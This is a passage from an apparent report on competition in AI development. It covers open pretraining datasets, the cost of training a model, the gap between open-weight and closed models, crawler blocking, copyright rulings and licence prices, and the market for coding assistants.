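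A developer can test such choices cheaply with small models. In its largest small-scale experiments, Ai2 trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training each one would cost about $800 in computing under the assumptions in the cost example below. Models this small often score no better than chance on hard tests, so Ai2 also measures the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts choosing that answer.

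### From The Pile to Nemotron

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released The Pile in 2020, and Bloomberg later used it for part of BloombergGPT's general text. *Dolma* (2024) describes a collection ten times as large as The Pile, which Ai2 released that year. Several much larger collections appeared within two years.

| Dataset | Year | Main developer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | EleutherAI | 0.3 trillion tokens |
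| Dolma | 2024 | Ai2 | 3 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb | 2024 | Hugging Face | 15 trillion tokens |
| DCLM-baseline | 2024 | A group of universities and companies | 3.8 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | NVIDIA | 6.3 trillion tokens |
| Dolma 3 | 2025 | Ai2 | 9 trillion tokens, from which Ai2 chose a mix of 5.9 trillion |
| Nemotron pre-training collections | 2025–26 | NVIDIA | About 12 trillion tokens |

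Adding up the sizes of these datasets overstates how much distinct text an entrant can get from them. FineWeb, DCLM-baseline, Dolma 3 and the Nemotron collections all rely heavily on Common Crawl, so they contain many of the same pages. Some of the growth in dataset size also comes from rewriting existing text. The largest part of NVIDIA's collections, 9.1 trillion tokens of English web data, includes translated and rephrased text as well as original pages.

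*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier generation of Ai2's models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released the code, logs and thousands of intermediate versions along with the models' training data. New developers can use these to see what a normal training run looks like at each stage, which helps them notice when their own run is going wrong.

### Training the same model on different datasets

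Finished models are a poor guide to which dataset is best, because they also differ in size, design and length of training. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by using the same design and training method to train models on nine datasets, at four sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters. They then gave every model the same eleven tests, mostly of language understanding and common sense.

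Six of the datasets have mixed or unspecified licences, while CommonCorpus, Comma and MixtureVitae use permissively licensed text. The table gives results for the largest models. Its last column leaves out MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The researchers found that question-and-answer material in the training data helps a great deal on these two tests.

| Dataset | Training tokens | Average score | Average without the two tests |
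|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 67% | 69% |
| DCLM-baseline | 1 trillion | 64% | 68% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 60% | 67% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 57% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 56% | 59% |
| Comma | 300 billion | 50% | 56% |
| CommonCorpus (English part) | 300 billion | 47% | 53% |

Nemotron-CC-HQ, the higher-quality part of NVIDIA's web data, had the best average score. A developer using FineWeb-Edu would have gained 3 points by training on more than three times as many tokens, but 7 points by switching to Nemotron-CC-HQ and training on the same number of tokens. For a small company, choosing well among free datasets can improve a model more than buying several times as much computing power.

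Without the two tests, however, only about 2 points separate the three datasets at a trillion tokens. Much of Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead may come from text that looks like test questions. A developer that already plans to use post-training to teach its model to answer questions might gain less from this dataset than the averages suggest.

CommonCorpus and Comma trailed all six mixed-licence datasets at every model size. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine on the smallest models but fourth on the largest, so a developer that relied on a single small-scale test would have rejected it too early. It nearly matched FineWeb-Edu's average at 300 billion tokens, mostly because of the two question-and-answer tests. FineWeb-Edu scored 26% and 21% on them, about what a model would get by guessing.

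The training method mattered too. Hugging Face had trained a model of the same size on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and it averaged 54%. Nezhurina and colleagues averaged 57% with 300 billion tokens of the same dataset. A team that only downloads the data may do worse than one that also copies a good training method.

These models are very small by current standards, and the tests leave out programming, mathematical reasoning and long conversations. The rankings could change for a model twenty or a hundred times as large.

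### Using only openly licensed text

Most of these datasets carry some legal risk for developers who train on them, because the open licences on collections such as Dolma and FineWeb don't cover the web pages inside. The Pile has already been removed from its original host because of copyright complaints.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could train a language model using only public-domain and openly licensed text. They collected 8 terabytes of it from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, computer code, patents, parliamentary debates and court opinions scanned by Harvard's library. They also transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos whose creators had chosen an open licence.

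Web pages needed the most checking. The researchers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons licence. In many cases the licence did not cover the whole page, as when a copyrighted article credited an openly licensed photo. So they checked the thousand largest websites by hand and kept only those that licensed all their content openly. They also excluded synthetic text from models trained on unlicensed material, because nobody has established whether a developer can license such text freely.

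Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens from the collection. The models performed comparably to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets. This showed that openly licensed text is enough to train a useful model, although the Llama models used for comparison date from 2023. In the comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, Comma, the training mix taken from this collection, did worse than the datasets that use ordinary web pages.

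One likely reason is that patents, court opinions and government documents contain little about everyday matters, and few people publish practical guides, such as how to mend a puncture, in the public domain. MixtureVitae's better result suggests that a developer can make up for some of this by adding maths, code and instructions. Many of these additions are synthetic, which raises the same legal doubt that led Kandpal and colleagues to exclude synthetic text.

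### Olmo 3 and Qwen 3

Ai2's Olmo 3 is a stronger test of open data because it is much larger than the models in these experiments. Ai2 trained the biggest version, with 32 billion parameters, on just under 6 trillion tokens and released all of that data. Alibaba trained its open-weight model Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens and kept them secret.

The table uses Ai2's results to compare the 32-billion-parameter versions trained to reason step by step. Olmo 3.1 is an update with more post-training.

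| Test | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 78% | 71% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68% | 37% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86% | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83% | 90% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80% | 88% |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 58% | 67% |

Olmo 3.1 did better than Qwen 3 in maths and much better at following instructions, but worse at programming, logic and science. It was trained on a sixth as many tokens, all of them public, and came within ten points of Qwen 3 on each test where it trailed.

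Post-training could hide a weakness in the pre-training data, though. Alibaba didn't release a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 from before post-training, so Ai2 could compare only smaller models at that stage. Olmo's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55% in maths and 31% in programming, while Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67% and 46%. Qwen's extra data may well explain much of this gap, but its model was also slightly larger, and its data may have included more maths and code.

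Ai2 also set aside a few tests that it did not look at until the model was finished. On one of these, a programming test, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo scored 22% before post-training, and the older Qwen 2.5 scored 40%. The difference was smaller, at 9 points, on the programming tests that Ai2 had used during development. Ai2 may have partly tuned its data to the tests it could see, without training on the questions themselves.

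We can infer little about a model's ability from the fact that its training data is open. Two other fully open models each have 70 billion parameters, but on AIME 2025 Apertus, from a Swiss public consortium, scored 0.1% and K2-V2 scored 70%. Both developers publish their data, so they must have differed in which data they chose, how they trained, or both.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra and the data NVIDIA withheld

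NVIDIA released a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, so it takes less computation to train and run than its size suggests. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in two phases. The first 15 trillion covered a wide range of subjects, and the last 5 trillion put more weight on high-quality text. Filtered and rewritten web pages made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second.

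In NVIDIA's tests, Ultra was about as accurate as the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a large model on free data, but NVIDIA did not release everything it used. In Ultra's model card, NVIDIA (2026) says that "major portions" of the pre-training and fine-tuning data are public. Developers must ask for approval to download much of the code, maths and multilingual data.

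The card also lists private datasets. Some, including collections of regulations, translations and programming problems, belong to other companies. NVIDIA withheld several of its own, such as examples of software repair and exercises for handling long documents. The card doesn't give their sizes, so we can't tell what share of the training data they made up. Judging by their names, many are for post-training. An entrant can therefore copy most of Ultra's pre-training but would have to make or buy some of the material used to train it to complete tasks.

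Some of the public data also depends on unreleased data. NVIDIA used Qwen3, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight models to write much of the synthetic text, and the developers of those models have not released their training data. An entrant that downloads the text benefits from that training data without seeing it. If those developers stopped releasing models, the next dataset might be worse.

Adding a small amount of data can greatly improve a model in a specialised field. NVIDIA created a legal collection of only 4.3 billion tokens, partly from openly available court opinions. When NVIDIA added it to a smaller model's training data, the model's average score on more than 100 legal tasks rose from 65% to 75%. Some of the gain may come from practice with the type of question, because NVIDIA turned several legal datasets into quizzes. The collection also includes 5.4 million summaries of court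 opinions, so a legal start-up can now download summaries similar to those it would otherwise have paid to generate with a model.

Newcomers are already using NVIDIA's data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi, whose developers used NVIDIA's web text, code and maths. Their training data included about 690 billion tokens of questions and answers NVIDIA had made from web pages. They also trained twice on 117 billion tokens of NVIDIA's web text translated into German. A German developer could thus benefit from work NVIDIA had done mostly in English.

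### What training costs when the data is free

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is six operations per parameter per token. Two are for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens:

1. The model needs 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion operations, or about 1.15 × 10²⁴.
2. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, the work takes 800,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs would finish in about 33 days.
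3. At $2 per GPU-hour, the bill is $1.6 million.

The speed and price are assumptions, but Ai2's experience suggests they are reasonable. For the 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage of Olmo 3's training, the formula predicts about 730,000 GPU-hours. Ai2 used about 980,000, a third more, partly because of crashes and other engineering problems.

Training the model from scratch to the finished reasoning version took Ai2 about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days because Ai2 had to try several settings at each stage. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the improved version then took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about $230,000 more at the same rate.

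These figures leave out staff and most of the experiments before the final run. The Olmo 3 paper names about 30 core contributors. If each worked on the project for a year and cost $250,000, staff would cost $7.5 million, nearly three times as much as the computing. Ai2 developed its recipe on smaller models, which made failures cheaper, but a less experienced team might have to repeat an expensive run.

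A larger model costs more to train, even if its data is also free. The same formula gives about 4.6 million GPU-hours, or $9 million, for Nemotron 3 Ultra. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA used a faster, less precise number format for much of the training. The leading closed models probably cost far more.

A well-funded start-up can raise a few million dollars for computing, which established firms also have to pay for. Free text datasets have therefore removed much of the work of entering the market, but mostly for companies that can already afford engineers and GPUs. A smaller company would usually do better to fine-tune an open-weight model than to train its own on these datasets.

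### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People often judge how well open AI is doing by how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) puts the lag at two to five months on a combined ranking, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Hugging Face Report* (2026). Other recent estimates are similar; Epoch AI, for example, finds an average of four months since January 2026.

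*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, so the lag depends on the date of measurement. Developers of closed models may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

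The gap varies even more between tasks. On a test of software engineering in the Hugging Face report, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the problems, and the best closed model solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open-weight models scored below 10%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against tracking the gap over several years with one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects the period when it was designed. An old test may be too easy to separate the newest models.

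None of these figures measures the quality of open data, because the developers of most leading open-weight models keep their data secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Kimi could catch up with the best closed model without any free dataset getting better. The gap could also widen because closed developers had more GPUs, even if the free datasets improved.

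A better measure would compare fully open models with open-weight models of similar size. Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen 3 in April 2025, and Ai2 released the fully open Olmo 3.1 that December. In this one comparison, the fully open model took about eight months to reach roughly the same level and was still behind in science and programming. Ultra's results suggest a smaller gap for a developer with more money, though some of Ultra's data was private. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the data. That would require training the same model on a free dataset and on Alibaba's, which only Alibaba could do.

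### Why NVIDIA gives data away

Ai2 is a non-profit whose purpose is open research, and Hugging Face gets more users when people share datasets on its site. NVIDIA has a more direct commercial interest, because it sells most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. A start-up that saves a year of work on data may spend more on GPUs. Many of the companies that download NVIDIA's data are its potential customers, whereas drug companies and search companies have reason to hoard data that would help their competitors.

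NVIDIA's models also help promote its hardware. According to a Hugging Face study cited in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *In the Past Seven Months, US Open-Source Models Copied China's Homework* (2026), NVIDIA and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of the year. Many were versions tuned to each company's own chips. NVIDIA trained Ultra in a number format that its newest chips are designed to handle, and promotes the model's speed on them.

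NVIDIA may also publish data to avoid depending on a few very large customers. If only three or four companies could train good models, they could bargain harder over chip prices or switch to their own chips, as Google has largely done. Selling to many smaller developers would be safer for NVIDIA.

These motives could change. If NVIDIA started to earn much more from its own models, it would have a reason to keep its best data private. It could also decide that its chips would sell just as well without the free datasets. Other projects might not be able to replace NVIDIA, partly because it helps fund them. In 2025, for example, it joined the US National Science Foundation in a $152 million programme to fund Ai2's open models.

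Entrants would still have the data they had already downloaded. Most of what a model learns about grammar, arithmetic or history from a 2025 dataset will be just as useful in 2030. But NVIDIA's collections contain no web text or code from after September 2025. A coding assistant trained only on this data would lack information about later versions of programming tools, and a chatbot would need to search the web for recent events.

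Someone else could continue the work. The cleaning tools are free, and rewriting text has become cheap. If a small model wrote 10,000 tokens a second on one GPU, a trillion tokens would take about 28,000 GPU-hours, or $56,000 at $2 an hour. Even at ten times that cost, a university consortium or a government could afford it. A public project could build on existing work, but it might struggle to match NVIDIA's pace. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 25-trillion-token training corpus for a model that came out only two months before Ultra.

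All of these datasets depend on new web pages from Common Crawl or a similar archive. That supply may be harder to replace than NVIDIA's funding, because a growing number of websites now block AI crawlers.

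## Crawler blocks, copyright and paid licences for web text

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Common Crawl runs one called CCBot, and OpenAI collects training data with one called GPTBot. Since 2023 many popular websites, especially news sites, have told AI companies not to crawl them, and some now charge for access. A company that copied those sites earlier still has its copies. If a newcomer can't make the same copies today, these restrictions could restore part of the advantage that established firms lost when free text datasets became available.

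### How a site refuses a crawler

| Method | What the site's owner does | What stops a crawler that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Lists crawlers and the pages they should avoid | Nothing technical |
| Terms of service | Forbids copying or AI training in the site's legal terms | Possibly a lawsuit |
| Network-level blocking | Has a server refuse to send pages to the crawler | The refusal, unless the crawler disguises itself |

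The most common way to block crawlers is robots.txt, a short text file that they are supposed to read first. A site owner can refuse OpenAI's training crawler with two lines, `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /`. But *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the official standard for these files describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization".

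Well-known crawlers mostly follow the rules websites set for them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did so. Others have been less compliant. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the current system, describes how the AI search company Perplexity fetched pages from sites that had refused its crawler, using crawlers that did not identify themselves and kept changing their network addresses.

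Terms of service can be more precise. An owner can allow search engines but forbid AI training, or forbid anyone to build a competing product from the content. However, most crawlers don't read them, and courts may not hold a company to terms it never actively accepted. Some publishers are about to test this. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that they have added search-only contracts to their terms and plan to bill AI companies, then sue those that don't pay.

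Network-level blocking is the strongest method. A company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, sits between a site and its visitors and can block crawlers. Bypassing such controls may also be illegal. Reddit sued Perplexity for allegedly using other companies' scraping tools to get its posts, and a judge let the case proceed, finding it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to bypass access controls (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*).

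### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of websites' rules for crawlers. It covered 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three free datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The study used old copies from the Internet Archive to track each site's rules from January 2016 to April 2024.

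In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' text came from sites that completely refused at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and among the largest sources it was 20–33%. Terms of service were much stricter, with 45% of the text in C4 coming from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use.

The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it refused only OpenAI. Of the text from C4's largest sources, 26% was on sites that refused OpenAI, 13% on sites that refused Common Crawl, and 5% on sites that refused Cohere, a smaller developer. Longpre and colleagues think site owners often don't know about the less famous crawlers. A start-up could therefore be allowed to crawl more of the web than OpenAI.

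By September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely blocked GPTBot and 9.5% completely blocked CCBot, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. The rate for GPTBot was 25% among the top thousand sites and 4% among shopping sites. It was 34% among news outlets, and 55% among those that a media-rating service considered highly factual. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of 3,369 reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9% of 710 misinformation sites.

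Few young software companies refuse AI training crawlers. In October 2026, Mehri and colleagues read the website rules of 569 start-ups that sell to businesses and found that only 18 (3.2%) refused one. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but the result is unsurprising because start-ups want AI models to have information about their products. Newspapers, by contrast, lose money if people read a chatbot's summary instead of the article.

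The refusals have started to affect what free datasets contain, though their quality hasn't fallen by every measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 parts of FineWeb and found that the share of text from highly factual news outlets had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share that the FineWeb-Edu filter would grade as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The filter grades each piece of text separately, so its grades wouldn't show whether most of the good reporting on a particular war was missing.

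### Cloudflare's defaults and prices

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on new sites unless the owner chose to let them in. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) explains that crawlers had previously been free to copy a site whose owner did nothing. Cloudflare also began testing a system called pay per crawl:

1. A crawler asks for a page.
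2. Cloudflare withholds the page and replies with a price.
3. The crawler asks again and agrees to pay.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and bills the crawler's operator.

According to Cloudflare, a site owner sets one price for the whole site but can let chosen crawlers in for free. Campbell (2026) reports in *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* that this payment system is now called Pay Per Use.

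Paying by the page could suit a start-up better than negotiating with thousands of publishers. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per page, a billion pages would cost $1 million and might contain about a trillion tokens. But a developer has to buy a page before it can judge the text. The FineWeb-Edu filter removed more than 90% of its input, so a start-up that wanted a billion good pages might have to buy over ten billion, for more than $10 million. A company with an old crawl already knows from it which sites are worth paying for.

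Cloudflare changed its defaults again in September 2026. On new sites, it now blocks training crawlers and agents that visit pages for a user from any page with adverts, but it allows search crawlers. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, add that Cloudflare blocks crawlers it has not verified. To be verified, an operator has to identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. Site owners may not list a start-up they have never heard of in their robots.txt files, but Cloudflare will still block its crawler until the start-up registers.

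Established search companies have a different advantage. Google uses the same crawler for search and for its AI products, so a site owner who blocks it disappears from Google's results. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say this gives Google access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies have. They work for Cloudflare, which sells crawler-blocking tools, and they don't explain how they got this figure. They also don't mention Google-Extended, a setting in robots.txt that lets owners refuse some AI uses of their pages without leaving search. Even when owners use this setting, Google's AI can still summarise their sites at the top of the search results.

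Cloudflare had planned to treat crawlers like Google's as training crawlers from September 15, 2026, which would have blocked them from any site that refused training. On that day, it instead announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) says owners will be able to refuse training and stay in search results. If this works as described, Google will lose some of the access its competitors lack.

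### Publishers and Common Crawl

Most free text datasets depend on Common Crawl, and publishers increasingly want it to stop crawling their sites. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group for large US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying members' protected articles and remove those it already had. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that Common Crawl's public opt-out list includes the BBC, The Guardian and the Financial Times. One entry on the list, from another trade group, covers more than 900 news sites.

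The publishers doubt that Common Crawl has done what it promised. The Atlantic reported in 2025 that the archive still contained many New York Times articles after the newspaper had asked for their removal, as well as articles from behind paywalls. Some sites send the full text to a visitor's browser before a script hides it, and CCBot collects that text because it doesn't run the script. Common Crawl replied that it doesn't log in to sites or evade restrictions, and that it obeys robots.txt and honours removal requests. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, Common Crawl says it has made the changes "to the extent technically possible" and never claimed that the work was complete.

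The publishers have good reason to object if an archive is giving away articles they sell. But deletion would mainly affect academics, who have used Common Crawl in thousands of papers, and companies that hadn't yet downloaded the archive, because it would not affect companies that already had a copy.

### What copyright law allows

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled, for different reasons, that training language models on books without permission was fair use.

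Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books, and could buy and scan printed books to do so, but that it was not fair use to download millions of pirated books and keep them as a permanent library. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He warned that models can flood the market with competing works, which will often make training on books without permission illegal, so authors with better evidence might win.

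Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement covers past copying and doesn't license future training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to withdraw any models.

Alsup's ruling suggests a much cheaper way for an entrant to get books. If buying and scanning a used book cost $20, half a million books would cost $10 million. That is a lot for a start-up but less than 1% of what Anthropic paid. This approach is still legally risky, because other judges don't have to follow Alsup and no US appeals court has yet ruled on training a generative model. The Ross decision concerned a legal search tool.

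The largest pending case, which combines lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still undecided in November 2026, as Authors Alliance reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). According to Tobitt, recent plaintiffs against OpenAI include USA Today Co and a group of more than 30 local newspaper companies with 400 titles between them. News publishers may have a stronger argument about market harm than the authors who sued Meta, because AI companies already pay some publishers for the same kind of material.

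European law gives owners a clearer right to refuse. Under a 2019 EU directive, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analysing them by computer), unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable, so a line in robots.txt may have legal force in Europe that it lacks in the United States. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these refusals. The directive does, however, let research organisations mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner objects.

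The directive lets companies keep their copies for as long as they need them for mining. It doesn't clearly cover objections that an owner makes after a company has copied the work. A company that copied a site in 2022 could argue that it may still train on that copy, while one that wanted to copy the site after the owner objected in 2024 would need permission.

### What licences cost

Most licensing contracts are confidential, so the prices below are mainly press estimates. Some deals include the right to show articles in a chatbot's answers as well as to train on them.

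| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Bennett, Coleman, publisher of The Times of India | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year |

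Book publishers have sold AI training rights book by book. HarperCollins offered its authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, half of it to the author.

A company that bought licences from all five sellers in the table would pay $138 million a year, assuming $50 million to News Corp and $20 million to The New York Times.

- **A start-up** with $200 million to last two years would owe $276 million, or 138% of its funds.
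- **A large laboratory** would hardly notice. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate it earns $68 billion a year, and the licences would cost 0.2% of it.

Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, also argues in *AI Essentials* that deals worth many millions a year could keep them out of AI development, though it gives no calculation. But the example probably overstates the cost, because a publisher might charge a small company less. The start-up could also buy fewer licences, and the two Indian deals alone would take 8% of its money.

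A start-up can train a competent model without these licences, as Olmo 3 showed. Licences matter more for a chatbot that answers questions about current news, and a new company offering one faces problems besides price. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and describe licensing as still "largely bespoke". OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to the Reuters Institute, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. A marketplace with posted prices would help a company that can't afford a team of negotiators.

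Licences also determine which AI crawlers publishers allow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild and Le Monde all allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other well-known AI crawlers. These licences may not be exclusive, but for a company without one, the effect is much the same as if they were.

### The advantage of having copied early

Suppose an AI company copied all twenty years of advice on a gardening forum in 2022, and the forum blocked AI crawlers in 2024. That company can keep training on the advice for free, while a company founded in 2026 has to buy a licence or do without.

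If a forum blocks crawlers and starts charging for a licence after an AI company has copied the site, only newcomers have to pay. The fee can therefore count as a barrier to entry under both Stigler's and Bain's definitions. The block protects the company that already has the text, even if the forum's owner wanted to limit the power of AI companies.

However, the newcomer may not need to crawl the forum, because it can download an old crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected by Common Crawl before 2024 came from sites that had blocked its crawler by August 2025. That text was still in the dataset. As long as someone hosts such datasets, a company founded today can train on many pages that it could no longer copy itself.

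Even losing that text might not do much damage. On the learning curve with β = 0.3, a developer with 20% less data has only 7% more avoidable error, so an avoidable error rate of 2% would rise to about 2.1%. This assumes that the missing pages resemble the rest, but news sites and forums are more likely than shops to block crawlers. A model trained without them could be noticeably worse at explaining recent history or how to fix an unusual boiler fault.

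The old crawls are also incomplete. Common Crawl copies only some of the pages on each site, whereas a company that wanted a gardening forum's text could have copied every thread. Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much text they have that Common Crawl lacks. Copyright owners may also get more of the free copies removed, as happened with The Pile.

An old crawl doesn't include anything a site published after it blocked crawlers. For new material, the advantage lies with companies that can pay for licences and those, like Google, that site owners can't realistically refuse. This advantage could grow every year, while a private copy from 2022 is more likely to lose value as its facts go out of date. An entrant could get fresh pages from a smaller search engine that sells access to its index, but publishers are challenging that too. Tobitt reports that News Corp and a group of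 newspapers including The New York Times have sued Brave, which runs such a search engine. News Corp accuses Brave of selling copyrighted content to AI companies.

Creators can reasonably object that they still have a claim to payment. A photographer doesn't have to work for free so that more companies can compete to sell copies of her pictures. Some people will think it fair to pay creators even if that means fewer AI companies.

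Blocking new crawlers doesn't compensate anyone for the copies that older companies already have. A rule that charged companies for training on a work, no matter when they copied it, would compensate more creators and remove the advantage of having copied early. The Anthropic settlement worked a little like this, since the company had to pay for books it had collected years before.

Such a rule would need a way to find out who had trained on what, which could create new costs for small companies. California is considering a bill, AB 412, that would make developers list the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt that there is no complete list of copyrighted works to check against, and that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies.

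The effect of licence fees on competition also depends on how they are set. A fixed fee of $138 million a year would keep out almost every start-up. A fee of 0.2% of revenue would raise about the same amount from a company with Anthropic's revenue, but a start-up with sales of $10 million would pay $20,000.

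## Coding assistants, usage records and training on rivals' outputs

A company that wants to train a model to program can still download most of the public code it needs. Much of that code is on GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018 and which hosts more source code than any other site. In 2021 GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant. Copilot has since lost its lead to Anthropic's Claude Code, which was released in 2025. If private data still gives any company an advantage in this market, that data is probably records of how people work with the assistants.

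### GitHub's code and its open copy

Copilot at first ran on an OpenAI model trained largely on public GitHub projects, which other developers could also copy. In 2022 BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack, a free dataset of public GitHub code whose licences allow reuse. The first version had about 3 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages. In May 2023, about two years after Copilot first appeared, BigCode used The Stack to train StarCoder, an open-weight model that did about as well as the OpenAI model behind early versions of Copilot.

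GitHub also stores private code that competitors can't download. But it says it doesn't train on private projects merely because it stores them, so this archive has not given Copilot much of an advantage so far.

### How Copilot lost its lead

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the best recent figures on market position, from a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. The table shows the share of respondents who used each tool at work.

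| Tool | Owner | Earlier share | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 29% (mid-2025) | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | Anysphere, since bought by SpaceX | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |
| OpenCode | An open-source project | – | 7% |

JetBrains sells coding tools, but its own assistants had only 9%, so it had little to gain from these rankings. Claude Code has an even larger lead in public GitHub projects, where Amplifying (2026) attributes to it 77% of the 136 million changes that AI agents saved or proposed. Amplifying warns that the units differ between agents, and the count excludes private projects and work not labeled as an agent's.

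Several things besides data could explain these changes. Anthropic's models are very good at programming, but Copilot has offered them too since 2024, so model quality can't be the whole explanation. Product design probably mattered, because Copilot became known for completing lines of code, while Claude Code can take on a whole task, such as finding a fault, changing several files and running tests. Price matters as well, because Anthropic can sell its own model cheaply to subscribers, while a company without its own model has to pay for every query.

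Distribution helped Copilot less than one might expect. About 79% of developers have heard of it, and it remains more common in very large companies, many of which already buy Microsoft software. But developers can easily try a competing assistant on the same files. Cursor's founders didn't have to write a new code editor, because Microsoft gives away most of the code for VS Code, its own editor. Copilot's business may not be shrinking, even though its share is falling. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the use of credits for GitHub's agent features more than doubled.

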